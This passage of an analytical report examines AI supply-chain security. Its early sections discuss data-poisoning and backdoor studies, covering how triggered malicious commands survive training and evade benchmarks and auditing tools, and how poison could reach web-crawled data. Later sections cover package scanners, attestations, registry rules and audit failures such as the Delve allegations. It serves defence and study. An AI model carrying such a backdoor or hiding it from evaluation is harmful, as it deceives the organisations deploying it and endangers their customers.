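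The headline result also took far more than 250 documents. The researchers equate 0.0005% of their data with 2,500 documents, so 0.1% would be about 500,000. They also tested the 0.0005% rate, using the planted trigger and the largest model. That amount contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 2025 study, and the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the same setting at the full rate. This was a single training run, and an intermediate amount of poison succeeded slightly less often, so the low figures are noisy. The backdoor still had some effect at the lower rate, but nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents are enough to take over an agent.

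Larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite after post-training. Its poison made models prefer one brand to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. Before post-training, poison at 0.1% of the data shifted preferences by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. After post-training, the shift was 7.4 points in a model with 65 million parameters and 2.6 points in one with 1.3 billion. The two teams used different poisons and post-training, and Graf and colleagues' largest model was smaller than two of Hu and colleagues' three. It therefore remains open whether the largest commercial models are easier or harder to poison.

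### Testing the finished model

An organisation that can't inspect the training data can still test the model, and several frameworks call for some form of evaluation. Ordinary evaluation would not have revealed these backdoors. Hu and colleagues ran the same general benchmarks on their poisoned and clean models, and at 4 billion parameters the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. On a test of writing commands, the poisoned models chose the correct first word 67.2% of the time and the clean model 64.6%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. The retailer could therefore re-run evaluations as ETSI's standard requires, satisfy the assessor and still deploy a backdoored model.

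Tests designed to find hidden behaviour did somewhat better. Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had another model judge whether something was off. This flagged 100% of evaluations of models with an always-active preference, but also 30% of evaluations of clean models. An automated auditing tool that uses one language model to question another gave the poisoned and clean models similar scores. Direct questions worked substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger, because the questions seldom set it off.

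A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to guess it. In the 250-document study's fine-tuning tests, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor. Draganov and colleagues recommend adding methods that examine a model's weights and internal activity, but their own audits only questioned the models.

Triggers made of ordinary text may be easier for the target to find. A general benchmark is unlikely to contain the retailer's folder names, but a test in a copy of the retailer's own systems would. At 8% per try, a few dozen runs would probably reveal the malicious command if someone recorded the agent's commands. A framework could require such a test in terms an assessor could verify. The test would not detect a rare string that the attacker plants later.

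Hu and colleagues regard controls on the agent's actions as the more practical defence, since clean training data cannot be guaranteed. They suggest running the agent in a restricted environment, allowing only approved commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. They did not measure how well these controls work, but the reasoning is strong. If the retailer's chatbot cannot run downloaded scripts, a backdoor that orders it to run one will fail. A backdoor that told it to email customer records to a stranger could still succeed, because the chatbot needs its email tool. ETSI's rule on minimal permissions comes close to requiring this defence, which does not depend on anyone detecting the poison.

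### How accurate scanners are

Malicious code should be easier to find than a backdoor in weights, because a program can read it. Bhardwaj tested his own scanner for agent skills, SkillFortify, on a set he assembled of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. He reports no false alarms and an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, of 96.15%. These figures imply that the scanner caught 250 of the malicious skills and missed 20.

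The result is weaker than it looks. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless skills would still raise no false alarms on 270 of them about one time in 15, so the test cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Some of the malicious skills came from the ClawHavoc campaign, which was already public, and scanners usually do best on attacks their designers have seen.

Bhardwaj's paper also contradicts itself about one of the scanner's methods, which traces how data flows inside a skill. According to the abstract, the method found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed, but according to the list of contributions, it helped reveal attacks that pattern matching cannot see. If the abstract is right, matching known patterns alone would have done as well on this test set, and a new kind of attack might get past the scanner.

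Other tools have weaker results. MalTool, a study cited by Bhardwaj, generated 1,300 malicious agent tools and hid malicious behaviour in 5,727 real ones. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, did not detect most of them. A supplier that relies on antivirus software to meet the SOC 2 criterion on malicious software could therefore get a clean report while missing many harmful agent tools. Another scanner, SkillScan, was correct in 86.7% of the cases it flagged, but it was looking for security weaknesses, which 26.1% of the skills in that study had. Cisco warns in the documentation for its skill scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk".

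Incident reports are not enough to calculate miss rates for the scanners on public registries. ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face, for example, but calculating a miss rate would also require the number of malicious files that the scanner caught.

### Why most alarms can be false

Half of the skills in Bhardwaj's test were malicious, but in a public registry the share may be tiny. If a registry scans a million files and one in 10,000 is malicious, a scanner as good as SkillFortify on its own test would catch about 93 of the 100 malicious files and miss about seven. The number of false alarms would depend on how often it flags the 999,900 harmless files.

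| Harmless files wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 93 | 99% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 93 | 92% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 93 | 52% |

Bhardwaj's data cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, at which only about one alarm in 109 would be real. Checking every alarm at ten minutes each would take one person about 42 working weeks. For even half the alarms to be real, the scanner would have to flag fewer than one harmless file in 10,000. The benchmark had 270 harmless files, but a tester would need about 30,000, with no false alarms, to show that rate with reasonable confidence.

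The same scanner would be far more useful where malicious skills are more common. In Koi's first count on the ClawHub marketplace, 12% of the skills were malicious, and at that share only about 7% of the alarms would be false. Researchers confirmed 0.16% of the 98,380 skills on several platforms as malicious, and at that share 87% of the alarms would be false. An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without the share of malicious files where people will use the scanner.

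Scanning is still useful when most alarms are wrong. In the example, it cuts a million files to about 10,000, which include 93 of the 100 malicious ones. A registry can then run slower checks on those files or hold back suspicious uploads until someone has reviewed them. Scanning is less useful to a small company. If the retailer downloaded 500 files a year, it would get about five false alarms a year and a malicious file about once in 20 years. Its developers would probably have learned to ignore the warnings before a malicious file arrived.

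The malware requirements in ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 criteria do not set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate. An auditor can confirm that a scanner was running, but would need a separate standard to judge how well it worked.

### Checks that compare files

Pinning and signature checks don't have this problem, because they compare a file with an expected value without judging whether it is malicious. The chance that a different file would match a given SHA-256 hash by accident is about one in 10^77, regardless of how common malicious files are. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a damaged download, but the file is still not the one the developers approved.

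These controls fail because of weaknesses in how companies protect their keys and how their staff approve changes, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. A laboratory could not measure how often such failures happen by running the check repeatedly, because the mathematics would work every time.

Testing a hash check takes one altered file, but measuring a scanner takes thousands of files. A hash check cannot show whether the first download is safe, so the two kinds of control work best together. The retailer can scan and test a component before adopting it, then pin that exact file so the results continue to apply.

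### How closely laboratory attacks resemble real ones

Most poisoning experiments start with the poison already in the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how hard it would be to get it there through comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a large public web archive that many developers use. Of the comments they simulated, 71.9% remained after software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters of an open training dataset. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting.

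The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, and they acknowledge that protections against automated posting could lower the success rate. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain much less poisoned text. Having a model rewrite the web text, as some developers do, removed the gibberish type of poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Adverts, another way of placing text on other people's pages, did not work because the archived pages don't contain the adverts' text.

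Other routes, such as editing Wikipedia, may be more efficient. Souly and colleagues cite Carlini and others, who argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common training dataset. That would be more than the 0.1% Hu and colleagues used, although Wikipedia makes up a much smaller part of some newer datasets.

The models in these experiments are also small. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but their models had at most 4 billion parameters. Commercial developers often add a middle stage of training on high-quality data, and nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive it.

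Fine-tuning attacks are closer to real conditions. The retailer downloads a finished dataset from a stranger and trains on it, which is almost exactly what Draganov and colleagues did. The attacker doesn't have to get past a web archive or another company's filters. The models tested included GPT-4.1, a commercial product. The motive is still unrealistic, because the experiments made models praise countries and politicians, whereas a criminal would want to make money.

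Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This is an advantage if the inspection works. Inspection would probably catch crude gibberish, but with the disguised fine-tuning data, even filters set up with knowledge of the attacker's goal let through more than 94% of the poisoned examples.

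## Measurements of what is actually deployed

Pinning, signature checks and safe file formats protect only the people who use them. Researchers can measure some of this use because registries publish what maintainers upload. Their results vary widely, partly because some count uploads and others count packages, models or code repositories.

### The size of the review job

Cesarano and Monperrus designed their 48-project stack to represent a complete AI system, from collecting training data to answering users. They listed the roles such a system has to fill and asked a language model to suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then used package managers to list each project's declared dependencies and all the packages those dependencies bring in.

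The stack is not any real company's inventory. A language model tends to suggest well-known projects, and few companies need every role. The furniture retailer, for example, doesn't pretrain models. On the other hand, the count omits graphics drivers and other software that package managers can't detect, as well as the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components. A different set of 48 projects would probably give totals of similar size.

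The 48 projects contain 82.6 million of the 392 million lines of code, about a fifth. The other 309 million lines come from dependencies that nobody picked individually. Cesarano and Monperrus also found that 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, which any large web service might use.

An organisation required to review the third-party components in a stack like this could review the 48 projects, the 4,664 packages they declare, or all 11,508 packages, and claim compliance in any of the three cases. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 11,508 packages would take one person more than a year and a half. If each package then released one update a quarter, about 184 updates would arrive every working day. Reviewers also need to find the source code. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found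 that between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid link to a source repository. Software therefore has to do most of the checking, and it can only check evidence that publishers provide.

### Attestations and trusted publishing

Three measurements of how many Python packages come with attestations give very different answers.

In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) reported that more than 20% of uploaded files had come through trusted publishing and 17% included an attestation. These are PyPI's own figures, but it handles every upload and has little need to estimate. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of each package on PyPI, npm, crates.io (the Rust registry) and RubyGems, and found that only 2.0% to 6.6% had an attestation as of May 2026, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that 40% of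 the PyPI packages sampled in September 2026 had an attestation on at least one release.

All three figures can be right. A project that releases every week adds at least 52 files to the year's uploads and an abandoned project adds none, but each counts as one package. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, and in one sample only 13.7% of random candidates qualified. The 40% figure is probably closest to the retailer's experience, since companies mostly install packages that are still active. Even so, a rule that refused every package without an attestation would block most of those active packages.

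Attestations should also make it easier for outsiders to check a package against its source code, which could have exposed the October LiteLLM release. Solarin and colleagues tested this on 34,005 packages by rebuilding each one from public source code and comparing the result with the registry's file, ignoring differences that don't affect what the code does. Among packages without attestations, they could confirm a match for about 32% on PyPI and 27% on npm.

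Packages with attestations did much better, but mostly for other reasons. When the researchers ignored the attestations on those PyPI packages and located the source by other means, the confirmation rate was still 39.9 percentage points higher than for packages without attestations. Using the attestations added only 3.6 points. Projects that adopt attestations tend to have orderly build processes anyway, so comparing adopters with everyone else will overstate the effect of attestations.

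According to William Woodruff, who worked on trusted publishing, PyPI has no badge for it because using it does not show that a package is safe (summarised in *this week in package management*, 2026).

### Who checks the evidence

Attestations can stop an attack only if the person installing the package, or their software, checks them. Since November 2025, pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro searched GitHub in September 2026 and found 4,516 public repositories that had enabled it. This count excludes private projects and doesn't show what share of projects use the setting.

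The setting can block legitimate updates. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that the maintainers had published by hand. Of the repositories that use the setting, 994 make an exception for that fix.

The setting also misses many attacks. Among npm packages that attackers hit between April 2023 and September 2026, only 17.5% had earlier evidence for the setting to compare with. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, which produced 41 malicious releases. The setting flagged 17 of these releases, but the attackers could have avoided the flag on 15 of them by adding the evidence themselves. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41. Since version 11, pnpm has waited a day by default, although it installs a newer release if no older one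 fits the requested version range.

### Signed models and compressed copies

Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study by Jiang and others, which found that provenance information there was often incomplete and rarely signed, but that study came out two years before the model-signing specification.

Even widespread signing would leave out many of the files people run, because a laboratory's signature doesn't cover compressed copies like the retailer's. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. They asked whether an outsider could reproduce the file from the original weights using only the information the publisher had recorded. None of the 198 repositories that qualified passed, because none recorded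 the software environment that made the file.

The hash checks on compression that Cesarano and Monperrus propose are therefore not yet possible in practice, but the obstacle is modest. For four repositories whose publishers had disclosed their inputs, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and then reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly, or five on a different type of processor. They couldn't recreate one calibration file, so publishers would have to supply it. If publishers recorded these details, customers could trace many compressed copies back to a signed original.

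### Model formats

Figures on safe formats are older and less consistent. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that downloads of pickle models, which can run code when loaded, were still rising. Repositories that offered both pickle files and safetensors, Hugging Face's format that stores only numbers, had 1.70 billion downloads a month. Someone who downloads from one of these repositories does not necessarily load the pickle file.

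*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, found that only 6.6% of models released with weights used safetensors, even though it had become the default in 2023. This is hard to reconcile with *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), which lists safetensors among the four most common software labels in a snapshot of 2.9 million Hugging Face models. The 6.6% may reflect how the first study identified formats, so it is weak evidence.

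A new default mainly affects new files, and publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) reports that some developers had errors when loading converted models or found that the models performed worse.

### How complete AI bills of materials are

Erfan and colleagues also measured how much an AI bill of materials could contain if it were generated from public information. They ran OWASP's generator on the pages of the 97,940 models in their snapshot with more than 100 downloads. Because the researchers generated these documents themselves, the results show how much information is publicly available, not how many organisations keep an AI bill of materials.

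The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and the best was 68.7. These scores are inflated because 20 of the 100 points are for fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which the generator fills in for every model. However, some of the zeros make the scores too low. None of the 97,940 files had an entry for intended use, although many makers write about it, which suggests that the generator doesn't read that part of the page. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limits may affect which fields appear.

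The entry for datasets is more useful for judging supply-chain security, but only 39% of the files had one. If researchers found poisoned data in the retailer's public dialogue dataset, a search of these files would miss most of the models trained on it, unless their makers recorded datasets more often than average. The fields that Erfan and colleagues report also don't include a hash of the model file, which a customer would need to confirm that they are running the model described.

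### Agent tool servers

Nobody has a reliable count of the servers that provide tools to AI agents through MCP. Censys, a company that sells internet-scanning data, estimated in May 2026 that more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses were online. *Exposed by Design* (2026) used public sources to confirm about 640 active servers in July and tested 414 of them for security flaws. Since 640 is about 3% of the Censys estimate, the tested servers may not be typical.

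The servers also appear and disappear quickly. Of 464 servers the researchers confirmed in one scan, 193 were gone from the next, within three days. If the retailer inventoried its developers' remote tools on Monday, part of the inventory could be wrong by Thursday.

Counts of known flaws are smaller still. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers from a public vulnerability database, security advisories and GitHub issues. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) validated 24 vulnerabilities, 14 of which had the highest severity rating, "critical". These counts don't show what share of servers is vulnerable, because most servers have probably never had a security review. Both lists also cover accidental flaws in legitimate tools, so they would not normally include a tool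 like postmark-mcp, whose publisher deliberately made it steal email.

### What organisations say about themselves

Registries reveal little about what organisations do with the files they download. Outsiders can't see whether an organisation keeps an inventory of its AI components or checks its suppliers, so figures on these practices usually have to come from surveys in which organisations describe their own conduct.

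Truthful survey answers can be misleading. Nearly all of the 97,940 bills of materials had something in the description field, but only 211 (0.22%) had a meaningful description. A company that relied on these files could truthfully say in a survey that its inventory describes every model. Similarly, LiteLLM could have truthfully said in the summer of 2026 that it had a process for revoking leaked keys, even though one leaked key was still valid.

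Low figures in surveys are therefore more informative than high ones, because few companies would deny having a control that they have. A high figure is better read as an upper limit on real use. Respondents also may not know the answer, especially about tools that developers install without asking. Researchers would get better evidence by asking for something countable, such as the number of unpinned dependencies in a named system, or by reading configuration files, as Santos-Grueiro did.

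### Controls on paper and in use

The table compares controls that published guidance recommends with the best available measure of their use.

| Control | Where it appears | Measured use | Sample and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestations on packages | SLSA | 2.0% to 6.6% of packages | Latest releases on four registries, May 2026 (Solarin and colleagues) |
| Attestations on packages | SLSA | 17% of uploaded files | PyPI's own count, 2025 |
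| Trusted publishing | No governance standard or law | More than 20% of uploaded files | PyPI's own count, 2025 |
| Checkable link from compressed model to original | No governance standard or law | 0 of 198 repositories | Popular GGUF repositories, October 2026 (Liu and Tsai) |
| Model formats that can't run code | Joint guidance from eight cyber agencies | No reliable share | Hugging Face, 2025 |
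| Datasets listed in an AI bill of materials | NIST's Cyber AI Profile recommends the bill itself | 39% of generated files | Models with over 100 downloads, 2026 (Erfan and colleagues) |

None of the guidance in the table binds the people who would have to act. The maintainer of a small Python package has no reason to read SLSA, and the retailer can't make the maintainer follow it.

### When a registry decides

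A registry can change the behaviour of thousands of publishers at once. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a signature on every file, and Santos-Grueiro found signatures on 99% of the packages sampled there. PyPI used to accept signatures without requiring them or checking that they worked, and its review found that many were impossible to verify (PyPI, 2024). It now rejects any attestation that it can't verify at upload. Comparing two registries gives weaker evidence than a before-and-after test, but 99% would be surprising without the requirement.

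Defaults can have a similar effect. Maintainers who use trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub add-on produce attestations automatically. Sigstore reported at the launch in November 2024 that just over 5% of the 360 most popular projects had them. No later count covers the same 360 projects, so the growth since then is uncertain. In PyPI's figures for 2025, 17% of files had attestations and a little over 20% came through trusted publishing. Most maintainers who chose trusted publishing therefore also got attestations, probably without having to think about it.

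PyPI's newest rule is mandatory for publishers. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for any release more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). A release can contain several files, for example one for each operating system, and maintainers used to be able to add files years after publishing it. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version, and users who had pinned only the version number might have installed it.

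The idea of restricting late additions to PyPI releases had been under discussion since January 2024, but it stalled because some projects added files late to support new versions of Python. The March attack on LiteLLM revived it, and PyPI's staff then measured how many projects a restriction would affect. *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a thread on the Python community's forum, reports that 1,295 projects had added a file to a release at least 14 days old in roughly a year, so the new rule would affect two or three projects a day. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added support for Python 3.14 that late.

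The rule would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack, because both attackers published new versions. PyPI knows of no case in which anyone used the method the rule blocks, and it tells users not to rely on the rule until a formal standard defines it. Still, the rule applied to every project on PyPI as soon as it took effect, whether or not the maintainers had heard of it. Packagist, the main registry for PHP, similarly no longer lets maintainers move a stable version's label to different code. Attackers moved labels this way on GitHub when they attacked Trivy in March.

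The EU's legal duties can't yet be tested in this way. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement for a software bill of materials applies only from December 2027, so counts from 2026 can show at most that some manufacturers are preparing. The Act also lets manufacturers keep the document in their technical files without publishing it, so outsiders may never be able to count how many comply. By contrast, the effect of a registry's rule is visible in its upload records the next day.

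## How certificates are produced and what they attest

Outsiders usually see only a company's certificate, or a statement that a SOC 2 report exists. They can rarely see how the auditor reached a conclusion, whereas anyone can count the attestations on a registry. The answer to the sufficiency test's third question, whether anyone checks a control in operation, therefore depends heavily on auditors. In March 2026, an anonymous author accused the compliance company Delve of faking its customers' audits. Five days later, attackers hijacked LiteLLM, which had reportedly obtained its certificates through Delve.

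### Who decides what the auditor examines

A company that wants a SOC 2 report writes its own controls, describes the system it wants covered, and chooses among five topics: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Its managers sign a statement that the description is fair.

Most companies share their SOC 2 reports only with customers, but the research institute METR has published one. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers only the security of one platform on 1 August 2025. It does not assess whether METR's other systems are well protected.

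For a Type 2 report, the accountant typically asks for a list of events during the period, such as every change to the software, and checks a sample. Sampling finds habitual failures well but often misses occasional ones. If five of a company's 500 releases in the period skipped the approval step, an accountant who checked 25 releases at random would have about a 23% chance of picking at least one of the five.

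ISO writes ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 but does not certify anyone. A separate certification body does that, and the company seeking certification sets the scope, which can be the whole organisation or a single product.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 report | ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The company, in its system description | The company, in its scope statement |
| What the auditor examines | Samples of records from a period, often three to twelve months | Documents first, then interviews and samples of records |
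| How often | Usually once a year | A full audit every three years, with shorter visits in between |
| Who pays | The company | The company |
| Who oversees the auditor | State licensing boards, and other accounting firms through peer review | A national accreditation body, if the certification body has accreditation |
| What a customer sees | A long report with the tests and any failures, usually in confidence | A short certificate that states the scope |

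Companies pay for their certification audits, just as they pay for audits of their accounts. But a company that mainly wants a certificate to show customers has a reason to choose a quick and lenient auditor.

Peer review is one of the main US safeguards against lenient accountants. Another accounting firm examines some of a firm's work and rates it pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. According to Secureframe's *AICPA peer review*, the next review is normally due three years and six months after the end of the year covered by the last one. A busy firm could issue hundreds of SOC 2 reports in that time. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first review. Both companies sell products in this market, but the timing rules they describe come from the profession's programme.

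National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK, check only the certification bodies that apply to them. Unaccredited bodies can also sell ISO certificates, so customers have to look for the accreditor's mark.

### A hosted service in scope, a release pipeline outside it

Many companies that publish open-source software make their money by hosting it for customers. Those customers ask for the SOC 2 report, so the company describes the hosted service as the system. Langfuse makes open-source software for monitoring language-model applications. Its *SOC 2 Type II Compliance* says that "Langfuse Cloud" completed the audit but does not mention the software that people install on their own servers. The full report may cover more, but Langfuse offers it only to customers on certain paid plans.

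Suppose the maker of the furniture retailer's gateway runs a hosted service and also uploads a free package to PyPI. The accountant checks who can log in to the hosted servers and whether someone approved each change to them. The token for uploading to PyPI doesn't give access to those servers, so it may not be on any list the accountant receives. An attacker could steal the token and publish a malicious package even if every control the accountant tested was working. The retailer installed the package, so the maker's report would cover a service the retailer doesn't use.

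The March attack on LiteLLM may have been such a case. LiteLLM said its hosted service was unaffected because the service did not depend on the PyPI releases, according to the trade publication TechInformed. An accountant who had examined only that service could have stood by a clean opinion. LiteLLM doesn't state on its public pages whether its SOC 2 report covered the release pipeline. It does tell prospective customers there that the enterprise and open-source versions share one image and one version number, so a customer could easily assume that one audit covers both.

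### The allegations against Delve

Delve sold software that it promised would get companies through SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and similar audits in days instead of months. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. In *Delve* (2026), the anonymous DeepDelver, who claims to work for one of Delve's customers, alleges that Delve left a spreadsheet of customers' confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the leaked reports were fraudulent.

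The central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' test procedures and conclusions itself, and that audit firms signed the reports without checking them. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also reports an allegation that some conclusions were written before the observation period ended. This would be especially serious, because an auditor who has watched a control for four months cannot honestly report how it worked over six.

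DeepDelver also says the author's own company had to do little work. Delve's platform supplied ten ready-made risks, three security incidents for a simulation, and minutes of board meetings that had not taken place, and staff clicked to accept them. A public page listed the company's security measures before anyone had started work. During the sale, the price for SOC 2 fell from $15,000 to $6,000, and the lower price included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a paid attempt to break in). Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, that would be only $30 an hour. The author says the test never happened.

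The author admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. If the account is true, customers were victims but also partly responsible.

Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained an identical string of text. This is weaker evidence of careless auditing than it sounds, because SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard wording, and reports prepared with the same software would share phrases even if every auditor had been diligent. Identical test results for companies with very different systems would be much stronger evidence.

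Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also defends standardised wording as normal in compliance work. In a later reply, Delve described the anonymous posts as containing fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context. On 24 March it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, according to TechInformed.

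The accountant who signs a SOC 2 opinion is responsible for it, as Delve says. But Delve is accused of writing the conclusions that accountants signed, and the signatures don't show whether this is true. If the accountants didn't check anything, the customer's report provides no assurance, regardless of who drafted it.

The Tech reported in April that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had dropped the company. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) posted a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. The AICPA promises action if the auditors involved breached professional standards, had not enrolled in peer review or had no licence. It can discipline only its own members, and it refers unlicensed firms to state boards. No court, regulator or professional body seems to have published a finding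 on whether the allegations are true.

The AICPA has also issued guidance to peer reviewers on SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, warning that some firms are "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms". According to CertPro's *AICPA SOC 2 guidance peer reviewers*, reviewers should examine several SOC 2 engagements at firms that do many, and look at how the firms use templates. Examining several makes sense because a reviewer who reads only one report cannot tell that its conclusions were copied from another.

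Even if the allegations are true, Delve's customers did not necessarily have poor security. Scape, a Delve customer, argues in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve, and that the report only raises doubts about whether Delve and the auditors verified them. The distinction is fair, but it leaves Scape's customers with only the company's word for the controls.

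### What LiteLLM held in 2026

When it was attacked in March 2026, LiteLLM claimed to hold SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Sources differ on whether it had a Type 1 or a Type 2 report, probably because its web pages changed. A copy of its *Data Security* page from before mid-April 2025 lists a Type 1 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, with a Type 2 report due by 15 April 2025. TechInformed found that by March 2026 LiteLLM claimed SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification on one page, and offered customers both types of SOC 2 report and the ISO report on another.

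Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that Delve had handled LiteLLM's SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certifications. Whether an auditor properly tested LiteLLM's controls remains in dispute.

On 30 March, six days after the attack, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, wrote in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was identifying independent auditors. The announcement did not mention Delve.

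LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, published on 8 September, states that the new report completes the recertification, so the SOC 2 part was complete six weeks before the October compromise. There is no public sign that LiteLLM ever completed the ISO/IEC 27001 part. The announcement doesn't mention that standard or name the auditor, and LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* now lists only the SOC 2 Type 2 report under audits and certifications. That page also claims that the company has an information security management system, which is what ISO/IEC 27001 certifies, but a company can have one without a certificate.

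Even if the new report is accurate, it may have been little use to customers in October, because its observation period ended before 8 September. The attacker got into LiteLLM's systems on 10 October, and the company relaxed its release approvals later that month. Companies often cover the time since their last report with a letter in which their own managers state that nothing important has changed, but no auditor tests that claim.

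The leaked master key is more awkward for the auditor, because it was valid from May and so probably during part of the observation period. Whether the auditor should have found it depends on whether the report covered the experimental agent platform that the key gave access to.

### Bad audits and good audits of the wrong things

If the accusations against Delve are true, LiteLLM's certificates may have been unreliable evidence of safety in March because nobody had done the checking. But a careful auditor who examined the wrong things might also have issued them.

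If the release pipeline was in scope, a diligent accountant might well have questioned the shared build environment and the permanent PyPI token behind the March attack. The accountant probably wouldn't have questioned the unpinned scanner, since no SOC 2 criterion mentions pinning. With only the hosted service in scope, the accountant might not have seen any of these weaknesses.

By the time of the October compromise, LiteLLM had changed its compliance platform and commissioned a new audit, but attackers still got a malicious release out through the official pipeline. This makes it harder to blame Delve alone, and I think it somewhat favours the explanation that auditors check the wrong things or check too early. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from one company, the September report is not public, and the new audit may also have been poor.

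A customer who has the full report can look for signs of either problem. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, by lawyers at Jackson Lewis, recommends asking who performed the audit and whether they had conflicts of interest, which might expose a bad audit. It also recommends checking whether the report covers the systems the customer depends on or "carves out" some of them, when the testing took place, and what has changed since. These questions could reveal that a good audit covered the wrong things. The lawyers suspect the practices alleged at Delve are not the norm but acknowledge that nobody can tell how widespread they are.

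The retailer would struggle to ask any of these questions because it downloaded its gateway for free and so has no contract that entitles it to see a report.

### Continuous evidence and compulsory audits

Compliance platforms offer to supplement the yearly sample with continuous evidence. Their software connects to a company's cloud and code-hosting accounts and checks the settings automatically, perhaps every day. If the company made 500 releases, the software could check every one for an approval. Delve claims to have more than 600 automated tests, but DeepDelver claims that most of Delve's connections to other services were just forms for uploading screenshots.

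Genuine continuous checks would fix the problems of sampling and stale evidence, but only for the systems a company connects. A daily check of LiteLLM's release repository might have flagged the relaxed approval rule in October. But the company had changed the rule deliberately, so its staff could have dismissed the alert or updated the expected setting.

What an audit covers may matter more than how often it happens. The AICPA has proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A criterion that named release pipelines would make it much harder for a software supplier to leave them out of the audit.

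US states are also starting to regulate AI audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028, and California's approach includes a registry of AI auditors. A registry could make it easier to identify and exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, the problem alleged in the Delve case. But it would not determine which systems auditors examine, so it would not by itself bring a release pipeline into scope.

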